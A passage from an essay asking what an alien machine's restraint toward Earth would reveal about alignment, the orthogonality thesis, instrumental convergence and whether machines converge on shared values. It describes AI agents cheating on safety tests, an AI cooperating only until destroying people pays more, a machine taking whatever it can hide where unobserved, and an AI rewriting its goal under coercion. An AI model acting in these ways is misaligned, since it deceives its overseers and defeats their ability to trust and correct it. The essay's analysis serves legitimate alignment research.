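where S is their present entropy, in suitable units, and S_max is the most they could hold. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this expression, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting. Waiting starts to pay only after it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such difference.

Even cold, lifeless matter would be useful, because the civilization could build containers from it to trap some of today's radiation before the sky cools further. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe is another reason to take over as much of it as possible. They acknowledge that their simple model ignores some features of an expanding universe, which might undermine both arguments. But if their physics is right, a machine that wanted as much computation as possible would not lie dormant and leave a nearby asteroid belt untouched. Waiting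 for the universe to cool seems the least convincing of the motives, although a machine might guard resources for later use for some other reason.

### Small goals and small powers

The machine may have limited goals. Having crossed interstellar space, it evidently has a purpose beyond its home system, but that purpose could be to measure the Sun's magnetic field for 10,000 years and send back the results. Sandberg and colleagues mention "stay at home" civilizations, whose limited wants can eventually be met with local resources. They warn that staying at home is risky if expansive civilizations are around, so our behaviour could matter more to such a machine than its task would suggest.

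A machine might also leave us alone because it can't hurt us. The 10-kilogram probe in Ivliev's calculation would release the energy of about 11 kilotons of TNT if it hit Earth at 1% of the speed of light, somewhat less than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. But it would have to shed that energy to stop here. After that it could threaten a civilization only by building something larger, and it might have lost the tools to do so a million years ago. Before people discuss a machine's motives, they should find out whether it can dig, build and move heavy objects, because if it can't, its peacefulness isn't evidence of restraint.

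### Why restraint says so little about alignment

A machine that destroyed its makers has as much reason as a loyal one to study possible rivals, hide from stronger powers or honour an agreement that others would enforce. A machine may have modest goals because its designers chose them carefully, or because training went wrong and left it caring about something trivial. Or it may leave us alone because it is broken. Only moral regard for us seems clearly more likely in a machine whose makers succeeded in aligning it, and even that connection is weak, since the makers may be ruthless and a machine may turn out kinder than its makers intended.

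Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of aligned machines and 60% of misaligned ones would leave a living world alone for reasons unrelated to morality, and that another 15% of aligned machines and 5% of misaligned ones would do so out of regard for life. In total, 75% of aligned machines and 65% of misaligned ones would show restraint, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.15. Observing restraint would then raise the probability that a machine is aligned from 50% to only 54%. If people could also establish that the motive was regard for life, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise to 75%. Most of what we could learn therefore depends on identifying the motive.

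### Observations that would separate the motives

| Motive | Costly help with nothing to gain | Where no third party could see | Lifeless and living worlds | If we become a threat | Suffering animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral regard | Likely, unless it has a rule against interfering | Same restraint | Uses lifeless worlds, spares living ones | Protects itself with as little harm as possible | Relieves suffering, unless it has a rule against interfering |
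| Study | No, but protects what it studies | Same restraint, to keep the data clean | Uses lifeless worlds, spares informative ones | Watches more closely, then stops us | Records suffering |
| Fear | No | Takes whatever it can hide | Avoids conspicuous work on both | Strikes without warning, or hides | Ignores it |
| Agreement | Only if the terms require it | Cheats if the others can't check | Follows the terms | Joins others in stopping us | Ignores it unless the terms cover it |
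| Ban on expansion | No | Obeys if loyal, expands if not | Leaves both mostly untouched | Seeks our compliance, then uses force | Ignores it |
| Waiting for the cold | No | Same restraint | Conserves matter on both | Stops us from using up resources | Ignores it |
| Modest goals | No | Same behaviour | Takes the little it needs from the easiest place | Reacts only if we endanger its task | Ignores it |
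| Inability | Can't help | No change | Can't exploit either | Can't respond effectively | Can't help |

A machine that rescued Earth from an asteroid might care about us, but it might also be protecting a research subject or trying to win our gratitude. Better evidence of care would be help that taught the machine nothing and that its beneficiaries could never have noticed. For example, we might learn that 3 million years ago it used a century's supply of energy to turn a comet away from a moon whose only life was microbes it had already fully catalogued. None of the self-interested motives would lead us to expect that. Finding no such act would be weaker evidence that the machine didn't care, because a machine that cared a great deal might still follow a strict rule against interfering.

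To learn whether the machine held back only out of fear, people could inspect places where it might have thought itself unobserved. A fearful machine might have hollowed out an asteroid and left the surface as it was. If the interior was also untouched, fear would be a less likely explanation, but it couldn't be ruled out, because a sufficiently fearful machine would assume that somebody could always see it.

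Comparing how the machine treated living and lifeless worlds would help distinguish most of its possible motives. If it had mined dead asteroids for ages and never touched a planet with life, a ban on expansion or a plan to save matter would be hard to believe. But a machine that cared about living things and one that only wanted to learn from them would both behave this way. To tell these two apart, people would need to find two worlds with almost identical life, perhaps because one had seeded the other. The second world would hold little new information, so a machine interested only in knowledge might use it for raw material, while one that cared about the creatures would not.

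How the machine reacted to a threat would be the most revealing test, but nobody should threaten the machine on purpose. A machine that cared about us might still defend itself, so we would learn little from seeing it fight back. We would learn more from whether it warned us first and whether it did more damage than it needed to.

Parasites have been eating their hosts alive for hundreds of millions of years, and any capable machine that was here during that time did not stop them. Vinding remarks that it would seem like bad news if a superpower were observing us and did nothing about even the most gratuitous suffering. Suppose a machine that cared strongly about suffering had a 20% chance of doing nothing, and one that didn't care had a 99% chance. If we first thought it 50% likely that the machine cared, its inaction would lower that to 17%. Inaction is weaker evidence against the possibility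 that the machine valued wild nature for its own sake. Many people who are fond of animals would not stop a lion from killing a zebra, and the machine's ethics could be like theirs.

### If our own AI goes unhindered

In Vinding's scenario, the probes study a rising civilization but eventually act to stop it from matching their technology, because they don't want to lose their influence over the future. Any equal would be dangerous, since two civilizations whose technology had reached the limits of physics would have similar weapons. The intervention might not be far off, since Vinding estimates that humanity will reach the physical limits of computing power within about 250 years if present rates of growth continue.

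So far nobody has stopped us. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the machine blocks rivals, and that such a machine would have had a 10% chance of acting by now. The fact that it hasn't acted lowers the probability only to 47%. If our AI systems one day launched self-replicating probes undisturbed, and a blocking machine would have had a 95% chance of acting before then, the probability would fall from 50% to about 5%. However, if the machine blocks rivals by killing everyone, the selection effect described earlier applies, and survivors should be careful about treating their survival as ordinary evidence.

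Advanced AI on Earth would worry some guardians more than others. The dark forest argument and Lane's account both suggest that a guardian would act early, because AI could turn a harmless civilization into a dangerous one very quickly. A guardian enforcing Hanson's ban on expansion, or protecting resources for a sleeping civilization, could let us build any AI that stayed at home. If we developed AI far beyond human ability and nothing interfered, that would be stronger evidence against fear as the motive than against a ban on expansion. The machine might also be too worn out to stop us. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he suggests that if the visitors' abilities had decayed enough, humanity might slip its AIs past them to colonize the universe.

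The machine's tolerance would not show that our AI was safe for us, because a self-interested machine would judge our AI by the danger it posed to the machine itself. It might tolerate an AI that destroyed humanity and then stayed on Earth, but it might well stop an aligned AI that was carrying out humanity's wish to settle other stars.

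## What an alien mind's goals would show about intelligence and values

If people worked out why the machine leaves Earth alone, they would understand one of its behaviors but might still not know its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. The debate over the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Nobody has yet been able to check how goals and intelligence are related in a mind that humans had no part in making.

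### Three claims with one name

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which named the orthogonality thesis, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a mind that could exist. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions, because a very simple mind has no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

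That claim is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not mean giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the machine's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He asks us to imagine a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources who wants to achieve some goal G and tries to design the best possible agent for it that could run in our universe. If the designer can succeed, an intelligent agent with goal G can exist. Anyone who denies this must hold that the designer would fail, and that a human society working on the problem for a million years and every alien society would fail too.

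Armstrong then argues for buildability, the claim that anyone who can build highly intelligent machines could build one with nearly any goal. One of his arguments uses an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. You could connect it to a much simpler AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and pick the one that served G best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who thinks nobody can build a superintelligence with most goals must therefore also think that nobody can build an oracle.

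The boldest claim, unpredictability, is that when somebody actually builds a machine, you can infer little about its final goal from how intelligent it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a view close to this. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, argues that superintelligences built with current methods could have an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers can hardly predict or shape those goals.

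Even if we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, Bostrom suggests that we could predict them from its designers' aims, if the designers were competent, or from the biological mind it was copied from, if it was a copy. He would not be surprised if evolved aliens cared about food, injury or their young. A machine they designed from scratch need not care about any of these, so it could be stranger to us than its makers.

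### One pointless goal against a thousand kind ones

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states the possibility claim as "there exists at least one possible agent" with the goal in question, so one example is enough to prove it. The claim doesn't require every kind of machine to be able to hold every goal.

If people found a machine that could outthink any human and had spent a million years counting sand for its own sake, they would know that great intelligence can go with that goal. This would directly confirm the orthogonality thesis for only one goal. But it would also weaken the usual objection, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that such a goal was pointless and give it up, because the machine would have had a million years to do so. Anyone who still doubted the thesis would have to explain why intelligence allows a mind to count sand but not to collect skulls, for example.

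Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying orthogonality. "Convergence" is the claim that all superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" is the weaker claim that they cannot have certain large categories of goals. The sand-counter would be strong evidence against convergence, at least if the small set is meant to contain only wise or moral goals. It would not refute incompleteness, because cruel goals might be impossible even if pointless ones are not. A brilliant machine that was cruel for its own sake would show that cruel goals are possible too.

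Neither machine would show that intelligent machines can be built to have almost any goal. The makers might have produced the machine's goal by accident while aiming for another, and been unable to produce any other goal on purpose. An alien oracle that answered every question accurately, whoever asked and whatever they meant to do with the answer, would be better evidence, because by Armstrong's argument it could be used to pursue almost any goal.

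Finding one benevolent machine, or even a thousand, would not affect the possibility claim, because the claim allows for benevolent machines. To refute it, someone would have to show that the other kinds of machine can't exist.

Finding a kind machine could be evidence about whether the values of intelligent machines are unpredictable, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of highly intelligent machines are kind if intelligence tends to produce kindness, and 30% are if it doesn't. Finding one kind machine would then triple the odds that intelligence has this tendency, raising a starting probability of 50% to 75%.

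This calculation leaves out what the makers wanted. If they wanted a kind machine and were good at their work, they would probably have got one whether or not intelligence pushes minds toward kindness, so the ratio would be close to 1. If they built the machine for conquest, its kindness would be much stronger evidence that intelligence has this effect. Suppose such a machine has a 50% chance of turning kind if intelligence pushes it that way, and a 5% chance if only a mistake could make it kind. The ratio is then 10, and the probability that intelligence pushes minds toward kindness rises from 50% to 91%.

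| The makers wanted | The machine wants | Possibility claim | Does intelligence tend to bring kindness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Kindness | No test | Hardly any evidence, because the makers' choice explains the result |
| Conquest | Kindness | No test | Evidence that it does, unless the makers simply made a mistake |
| Kindness | Something cruel or pointless | Proved for that goal | Evidence that it does not |
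| Conquest | Conquest | Proved for that goal | Some evidence that it does not, because intelligence left the makers' choice in place |

A single machine also shows us only one level of intelligence. If its archive held working copies of its predecessors, people could check whether each more intelligent version was kinder than the last while the makers' instructions stayed the same. That would come much closer to testing unpredictability than studying the latest version alone.

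### Why conduct hides the final goal

All of this assumes that we know the machine's final goals, meaning what it wants for its own sake. We would mostly see what it does, and machines with very different final goals may do the same things. This is because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means help with most goals. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving technology.

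A modest goal can still make an AI look greedy. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI has no better use for the resources, it may never stop.

An AI with a greedy goal can also look modest. If its only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, it may get the most digits by helping the people around it, and its record of cooperation might be perfect. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them.

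Even an accurate reading of the final goal could mislead us, because a machine may have changed its goal for strategic reasons. Bostrom mentions an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners inspect the result. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a case of coercion. A stronger AI captures an AI that wants paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it can find if the captive refuses, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The captive concludes that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

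If we later met that machine, its love of ecosystems would be sincere, but we would learn nothing from it about which goals intelligence leads to by itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that AIs in highly competitive surroundings might end up with nearly the same goals, because those goals influence others most favourably.

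### How far different goals lead to the same means

The stronger instrumental convergence is, the less an alien machine's behavior would reveal about its goals, and several philosophers think Bostrom overstated it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to study what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that leave more options open later. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, reports no bias towards any of the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

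A toy example shows how a bias towards keeping options open could arise. A machine has two choices, and its goals give each possible outcome a random value. If each choice leads to a single outcome, the machine is equally likely to prefer either. If the first choice instead lets it pick later from three outcomes, that choice is better three times out of four, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best.

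For many goals, this bias toward keeping options open may be a reason for restraint rather than conquest. Taking Earth apart would permanently rule out any future with a living Earth, and a machine that waited could still do it later. Earth's material would open up some new options, but the machine could get nearly all of what it needed elsewhere.

If Gallow is right, restraint is weaker evidence of kindness than it first appears. If we start with a 10% probability that a machine is kind, and assume that 75% of kind machines would leave a living world alone, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the others would strip it for materials. If 95% would, restraint is 15 times as likely from a kind machine, and observing it raises the probability of kindness to 63%. If only half would, restraint is 1.5 times as likely, and the probability rises to just 14%. By the same reasoning,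 a machine that did strip living worlds would reveal more about its particular goals, since we could no longer assume that almost any goal would have led it to do so.

The result depends on picking desires at random, but Armstrong points out that real designers aim for a narrow set of them. A machine that has crossed interstellar space probably also has a goal that travel helps it achieve, and such goals may need more material than the average goal.

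Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the argument at an earlier step. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that resources promote most goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. On other accounts, the action must fit the goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence, and that accepting either one weakens the case for it.

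If the sand-counter reaches Earth with a 99.9999% chance of finishing its count, dismantling the planet might add another 0.00009 percentage points. On the probabilistic account, dismantling Earth then promotes the machine's goal, but this gives us little reason to predict that the machine will do it, since any small drawback or competing concern would outweigh the gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that an AI may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without obliterating every rival. But a machine with a single goal and no drawbacks to consider would dismantle Earth for even the tiniest gain.

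Whether rational machines would keep their goals is also disputed. Gallow's result supports Bostrom, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. The argument seems right about what counts as irrational, but it is less useful for prediction. A machine that expects to make fewer paperclips after changing its goal still has a reason, beforehand, to avoid the change. If the paper is right about conduct too, a goal that had lasted for a million years would be stronger evidence of how the makers had designed the machine, because rationality alone would not explain why it lasted.

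### Choices that would reveal a goal

People would learn most about the machine's goals from choices that bring it no extra resources, safety, knowledge or influence. If it spends 1% of its energy every year on something that never brings it any of these benefits, it probably values that thing for its own sake, and the amount it spends gives a rough idea of how much. Looking for such sacrifices would be more practical than waiting until the machine had enough of everything, which might never happen, since Bostrom expects some machines to go on collecting resources and strengthening their defences indefinitely.

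People would find it hard to tell whether an alien machine valued an activity for its own sake or used it for something else. A machine that calculated pi for a thousand years might value the calculation itself, but humans have run the same calculation to find faults in new computers. Before calling an activity a final goal, people would have to rule out uses like this, and a more intelligent machine might have uses that they couldn't think of.

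A machine near the end of its life would be easier to interpret. Suppose the last machine of its line was failing beyond repair, had no successor to provide for, believed nobody would ever find it, and had enough power left for one more task. If it moved a comet away from a moon with life on it, or calculated a few more digits of a number, nothing on Bostrom's list would explain the choice. It might still have been following an old routine, so people would want to check whether the task required it to work out something new.

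Comparing related machines in different places could also help identify their goal. Armstrong treats an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If ten probes of the same lineage started at ten very different stars and each ended by building the same kind of garden, the gardens would be better evidence of their goal than the mines and power stations built first. However, the apparent gardens might turn out to be radiators, which the probes could need for many different goals.

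Whether people could read the machine's goal directly from its design would depend on the kind of design. Armstrong notes that some agents would have a separate utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), which a designer could replace. Neural networks and human beings have no such clearly separate part. If the alien machine also lacked one, people could have complete access to its workings and still not know its goal.

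Researchers also struggle to infer the goals of AI on Earth from its behaviour, although they can repeat a test as often as they like. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests on AI agents. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so even models from one company can behave very differently. These rates don't establish the models' final goals. A model might cheat because its final goal is a high score, or because it repeats shortcuts that training rewarded, and it may have no stable final goal. A model that rarely cheats may value honesty, or it may have learned that cheating is seldom rewarded. We also can't infer from these results whether intelligence brings better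 values, because the models differ in training as well as ability.

### What the critics would expect to find

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, can be combined with any goal. But they argue that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to question whether a task is worth doing, as an adult might when deciding to lose a chess game to a child. In their main example, a Go-playing AI is clever enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why it wouldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

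If they are right, an alien machine that had dealt with thousands of years of unforeseen problems should be able to question its own goals, and its archive might show that it had revised some of them for ethical reasons. A sand-counter that ran on fixed routines would be consistent with their view, but one that could discuss the ethics of its work as well as any philosopher and then went back to counting would be harder for them to explain.

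Häggström expects that kind of machine to be possible. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he argues that a superintelligence could consider every thought on their list and still reject some. It would have to use its current goal to judge whether another goal would be better, because it has no other standard. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will check whether changing that goal would lead to more paperclips, and usually it would not. If someone points out that killing all humans would reduce the world's pleasure, the AI can agree without treating that as a reason to change its goal.

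He concedes that this reasoning would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he examined moral realism as one of four challenges to Bostrom's framework, along with goals that refer to themselves, the difficulty of defining a goal in terms of physics, and the messiness of human motives. He judged the criticisms far from conclusive, but thought they were reason for caution about predictions.

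A highly intelligent machine whose goal was to count grains of sand would show that at least one part of the Tall Order was false, but not which part. There might be no moral truths, or the machine might have failed to discover them, or it might know them and not be motivated by them. People could question it about ethics to try to find out, but they have no agreed list of moral truths to check its answers against.

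A machine that had discovered the true morality might also be disastrous for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that acts on hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It would have a moral reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. If that view is true and the Tall Order holds, we should not expect such a machine to leave Earth intact for long.

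Moral rationalists hold that a fully rational agent would be motivated to act morally. Müller and Cannon trace this idea to Kant and the opposing view to Hume, who thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

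If somebody found a brilliant, cruel machine, moral rationalists could likewise say that it was intelligent but not fully rational. Their theory would survive, but it would give no assurance that powerful machines won't be cruel. To make the theory testable, they would have to predict some other mistake that a cruel machine would make. If people searched a million years of its records and found no failure of reasoning except the cruelty itself, calling the machine irrational would add nothing to calling it cruel.

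The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the unpredictability claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Aaronson (2025) doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". For humans, he explains, the orthogonality thesis would mean that a PhD makes you no less likely to become a Nazi. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, cites his argument that anyone who accepts the practical version must stop believing that education and knowledge improve people morally. One reader replied that it had never occurred to them that college made students more ethical, and that somebody should test it. Another thought Aaronson was attacking a stronger claim than the thesis makes. He is attacking the practical version, which is stronger than Bostrom's thesis but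 matters most to people deciding whether to build such machines.

Educated humans are a poor test. Even if learning does make people kinder, it builds on human sympathies they already have, and their teachers usually want them to become good. An alien machine might have had neither advantage. If Aaronson's doubts are justified, we should expect machines to become somewhat kinder as they become more intelligent, even when nobody trained them to. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect the machine to have strange goals its makers never intended and to be mostly indifferent to us. But their claim about variety concerns AI built with current methods. If the aliens had written their machine's goals explicitly instead of training it, a good result would show that the aliens' method worked, and Soares and Yudkowsky could still be right about ours.

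Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a range of views between orthogonality and full convergence. A machine's final goal may shift as the machine reflects and changes, until it reaches a goal that is stable. Orthogonality implies that almost any goal could be stable, while the Tall Order implies that only one is. In between, there could be perhaps a dozen stable goals, each of which attracts machines that start with similar goals. Engineers would then have to give their machine an initial goal close to a good stable one. An old alien machine whose goal had stopped changing would reveal one stable goal, but not how many others there are.

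## Whether agreement among several alien machines would reveal shared values

Testing whether alien machines converge on the same values would require several independent lineages, meaning lines of machines that arose separately and have never influenced one another.

If ten unrelated machines seemed to want the same things, we would still have to find out why. They might have discovered the same moral truths, but they might also have come from similar species, survived the same competition, made a treaty, or gone wrong in the same way.

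### How much ten machines count for

Statisticians have a simple formula for how far related cases can stand in for unrelated ones. For n machines, where r is the correlation between any two of them,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

An r of 0 means that the machines have nothing relevant in common, and an r of 1 means that each is effectively a copy of the others. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n measurements are unrelated and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for a smaller number of unrelated measurements. Survey researchers make the same correction when they interview several members of one household.

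| Correlation (r) | 2 machines | 10 machines | 100 machines | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Ten machines with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. The limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation, so adding a million more of the same kind would not bring the total above 2, but adding a single machine with no connection to the rest would raise it from 1.8 to about 2.8.

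The r in the formula has to measure how much shared ancestry, contact or similar makers would make the machines alike even without convergence. People could not work it out from how much the machines agree. If intelligence led every mind to the same values, the machines' values would match perfectly, and anyone who read that as r = 1 would throw away the evidence of convergence. They would have to estimate r from the machines' histories, and the estimate would be largely a guess.

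Even a small chance of a hidden common cause limits how strongly agreement can support value convergence. If a question has two equally likely answers, ten independent machines would all give the same answer by luck about once in 512 times. If they would certainly agree under value convergence, their agreement multiplies the odds on convergence by 512. But suppose there is a 5% chance that an unknown visitor taught all ten the answer. The chance of full agreement without convergence then rises from 0.2% to about 5.2%, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 19. With a hundred machines, it would multiply them by 20. Finding more machines would hardly help, so people would have to rule out the visitor to get stronger evidence.

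Language models on Earth show how high r can get. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the preferences of these models become more alike as the models become more capable. The models are far from independent because they are trained on much the same human writing, so this similarity could come from their shared training rather than from value convergence.

### Discovering the same moral truths

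The most hopeful explanation of agreement is that the machines found out what is right. Parfit hoped that people who knew the facts and thought carefully enough would come to share their main moral beliefs. If moral truths don't depend on who is thinking about them, this hope should extend to aliens. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

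In *Evolution and Morality*, Ruse (1984) explains why people are moral without appealing to moral truths. Helping relatives spreads copies of the helper's genes, and helping others tends to bring help in return. Calculating the likely benefit of every favour would have taken time and a much more powerful brain, so, according to Ruse, our ancestors instead evolved to feel that they simply ought to help. He calls objective morality a "collective illusion" that lets us live together. He thinks we might feel morally bound to eat our children if we had descended from cave dwellers instead of savannah primates.

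Ruse then imagines two universes that differ only in that one contains an objective morality. Humans evolve in both, with the same beliefs and behavior. The moral truth makes no difference to anything, which he considers absurd for something that is supposed to bind us. If he is right, ten evolved species would be just as likely to agree whether or not moral truths existed, so their agreement would not be evidence for such truths.

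The philosopher Sharon Street puts the problem as a dilemma. If evolution shaped our values without regard to moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were correct. If evolution favoured creatures that could perceive moral truth, there should be biological evidence of this, but the simpler explanation is that certain values helped our ancestors survive. She asks what creatures that had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects would have valued. In a reply quoted in *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?*, the philosopher Erik Wielenberg answers that a moralizing species may need an evolutionary path quite unlike that of lions or bonobos. He adds that social insects are so different from us that it is hard to tell whether a moralizing species like them is possible under the laws of nature. A machine built by a hive species would at least settle whether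 such a species is possible.

Machines might escape these arguments, because a machine can reach a belief through reasoning that evolution never selected for. Ruse says that we believe 2 + 2 = 4 because those who believed otherwise left fewer descendants, yet mathematicians have proved theorems that were no use to anyone's ancestors. If moral reasoning works like that, machines of very different origin should agree most about questions that never affected their makers' survival. If Ruse is right, their answers to those questions should vary widely.

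Ruse does not expect aliens to differ from us in everything. He thinks rules of fairness, and the principle that we should promote the general happiness, fit well with what evolution would produce in social animals. But Asla (2017) reports Ruse's doubt that even the prohibition of rape would hold on every planet, since it may depend on accidents such as our species having sexes. (Ruse's essay on the subject is titled *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*) Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees that human morality comes from an evolved capacity but argues that a radically different alien morality is impossible. A single lineage with a rich and truly foreign moral system would refute Richards, but agreement among many lineages would fit both his view and the belief in moral truth.

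### Similar makers

If Richards is right, machines could agree because their makers had much the same history. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, describes a related idea called the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, which is that a spacefaring civilization descended from humanity would create about as much value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations would.

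Riché gives two reasons why this might be true, but only the first is a reason to expect alien machines to agree. The first is that evolution and competition may allow very few kinds of species to reach the stars. A species has to cooperate in large groups, pass on knowledge, use tools and avoid killing itself, which may rule out most imaginable minds. The second is that we know too little about how our ancestry affects the far future, so our best estimate for humanity is the same as for any other species. Because those estimates match only through our ignorance, the actual outcomes could still be very different.

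Human history offers mixed evidence on how tightly evolution constrains values. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) describes a wide variety of human ethical systems, although the Golden Rule appears in most of the major faiths. Those faiths all come from one species and have influenced each other for thousands of years, so by the formula above they count for little more than a single case.

If the machines agree because their makers were similar, machines that kept their makers' values should agree with one another more than machines that lost them. Agreement should also be weaker between machines whose makers were less alike. People could test this by comparing machines built by species that raised their young in families with machines built by species that scattered their eggs and left.

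### Values that win the race for space

Machines may also agree because those with other values spread less. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) builds on Hanson's point that whoever spreads most comes to dominate the future. An agent that values expansion for its own sake will spread further than one that worries about polluting space.

This selection can work within a civilization, where factions that want to expand gradually outgrow the rest, or between civilizations. Buhler expects competition within a civilization to matter far more, unless someone permanently fixes that civilization's values early on. He also sees no reason why values that matched a moral truth would be especially competitive, so a true morality that made its followers hesitate could lose.

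An important objection is that patient agents can expand first and pursue what they value later. Buhler cites an argument by Carl Shulman that agents who want to fill the universe with happy people leading interesting lives would be nearly as expansive as "Locusts", who want only to spread. If so, the race would eliminate few values. Readers of Buhler's post added that this selection looked weak among the humans now competing to control advanced AI, and that it could not matter much if even mildly expansive civilizations travel at nearly the speed of light. Faster civilizations do gain less near that limit. One spreading at 0.55 of the speed of light fills 33% more space in a given time than one spreading at 0.5, but one spreading at 0.999 fills only about 3% more than one spreading at 0.99.

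Any machines that people could find near Earth would be a biased sample, because all of them would have travelled here. Ten unrelated machines might all value exploration because the lineages that preferred to stay at home would be missing from the sample. This selection predicts agreement about growth, copying and defence, but gives no reason to expect agreement about music or the treatment of animals. It also predicts that machines at the edge of an expanding region will be more alike than those in its long-settled interior, where machines have not had to race one another for a long time.

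### Cooperation without contact

Agents with different values might behave alike because each expects the others to reason as it does. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the other does.

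Now suppose the other player thinks so much like you that it will make the same choice with probability p. If you cooperate, you can expect 3p points. If you defect, you can expect p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better once p exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because your choice doesn't *cause* the other player's. They would defect even against a near-copy of themselves.

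In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea to agents who will never meet. In a large enough universe, some distant minds probably make decisions much as you do. If you give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to yours. A machine that loved counting sand might then spend some energy on gardens, because it believed that distant agents who loved gardens were leaving some sand for it.

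Several machines that reasoned in this way could follow nearly the same policy while still having different final goals. To tell whether their goals differed, people would want to see how a machine acted after learning that distant minds did not reason as it had thought. It would keep gardening if it valued gardens for their own sake, but would go back to its sand if it had gardened only as its side of an imagined bargain with those minds.

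### Treaties, conquest and old acquaintances

Machines near the same star have probably met, so they might have negotiated common rules, or the strongest might have imposed its own on the rest. Bostrom points out that even enemies can favour the same norm. Two countries at war, for example, may both want someone powerful enough to step in and end the fighting. The machines could likewise all support a rule while agreeing about nothing else.

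There is also a selection effect. If machines with clashing values tend to destroy each other or drive each other away, the ones that still share a solar system will be those that get along. A visitor who counted only the survivors would overestimate how often machines agree.

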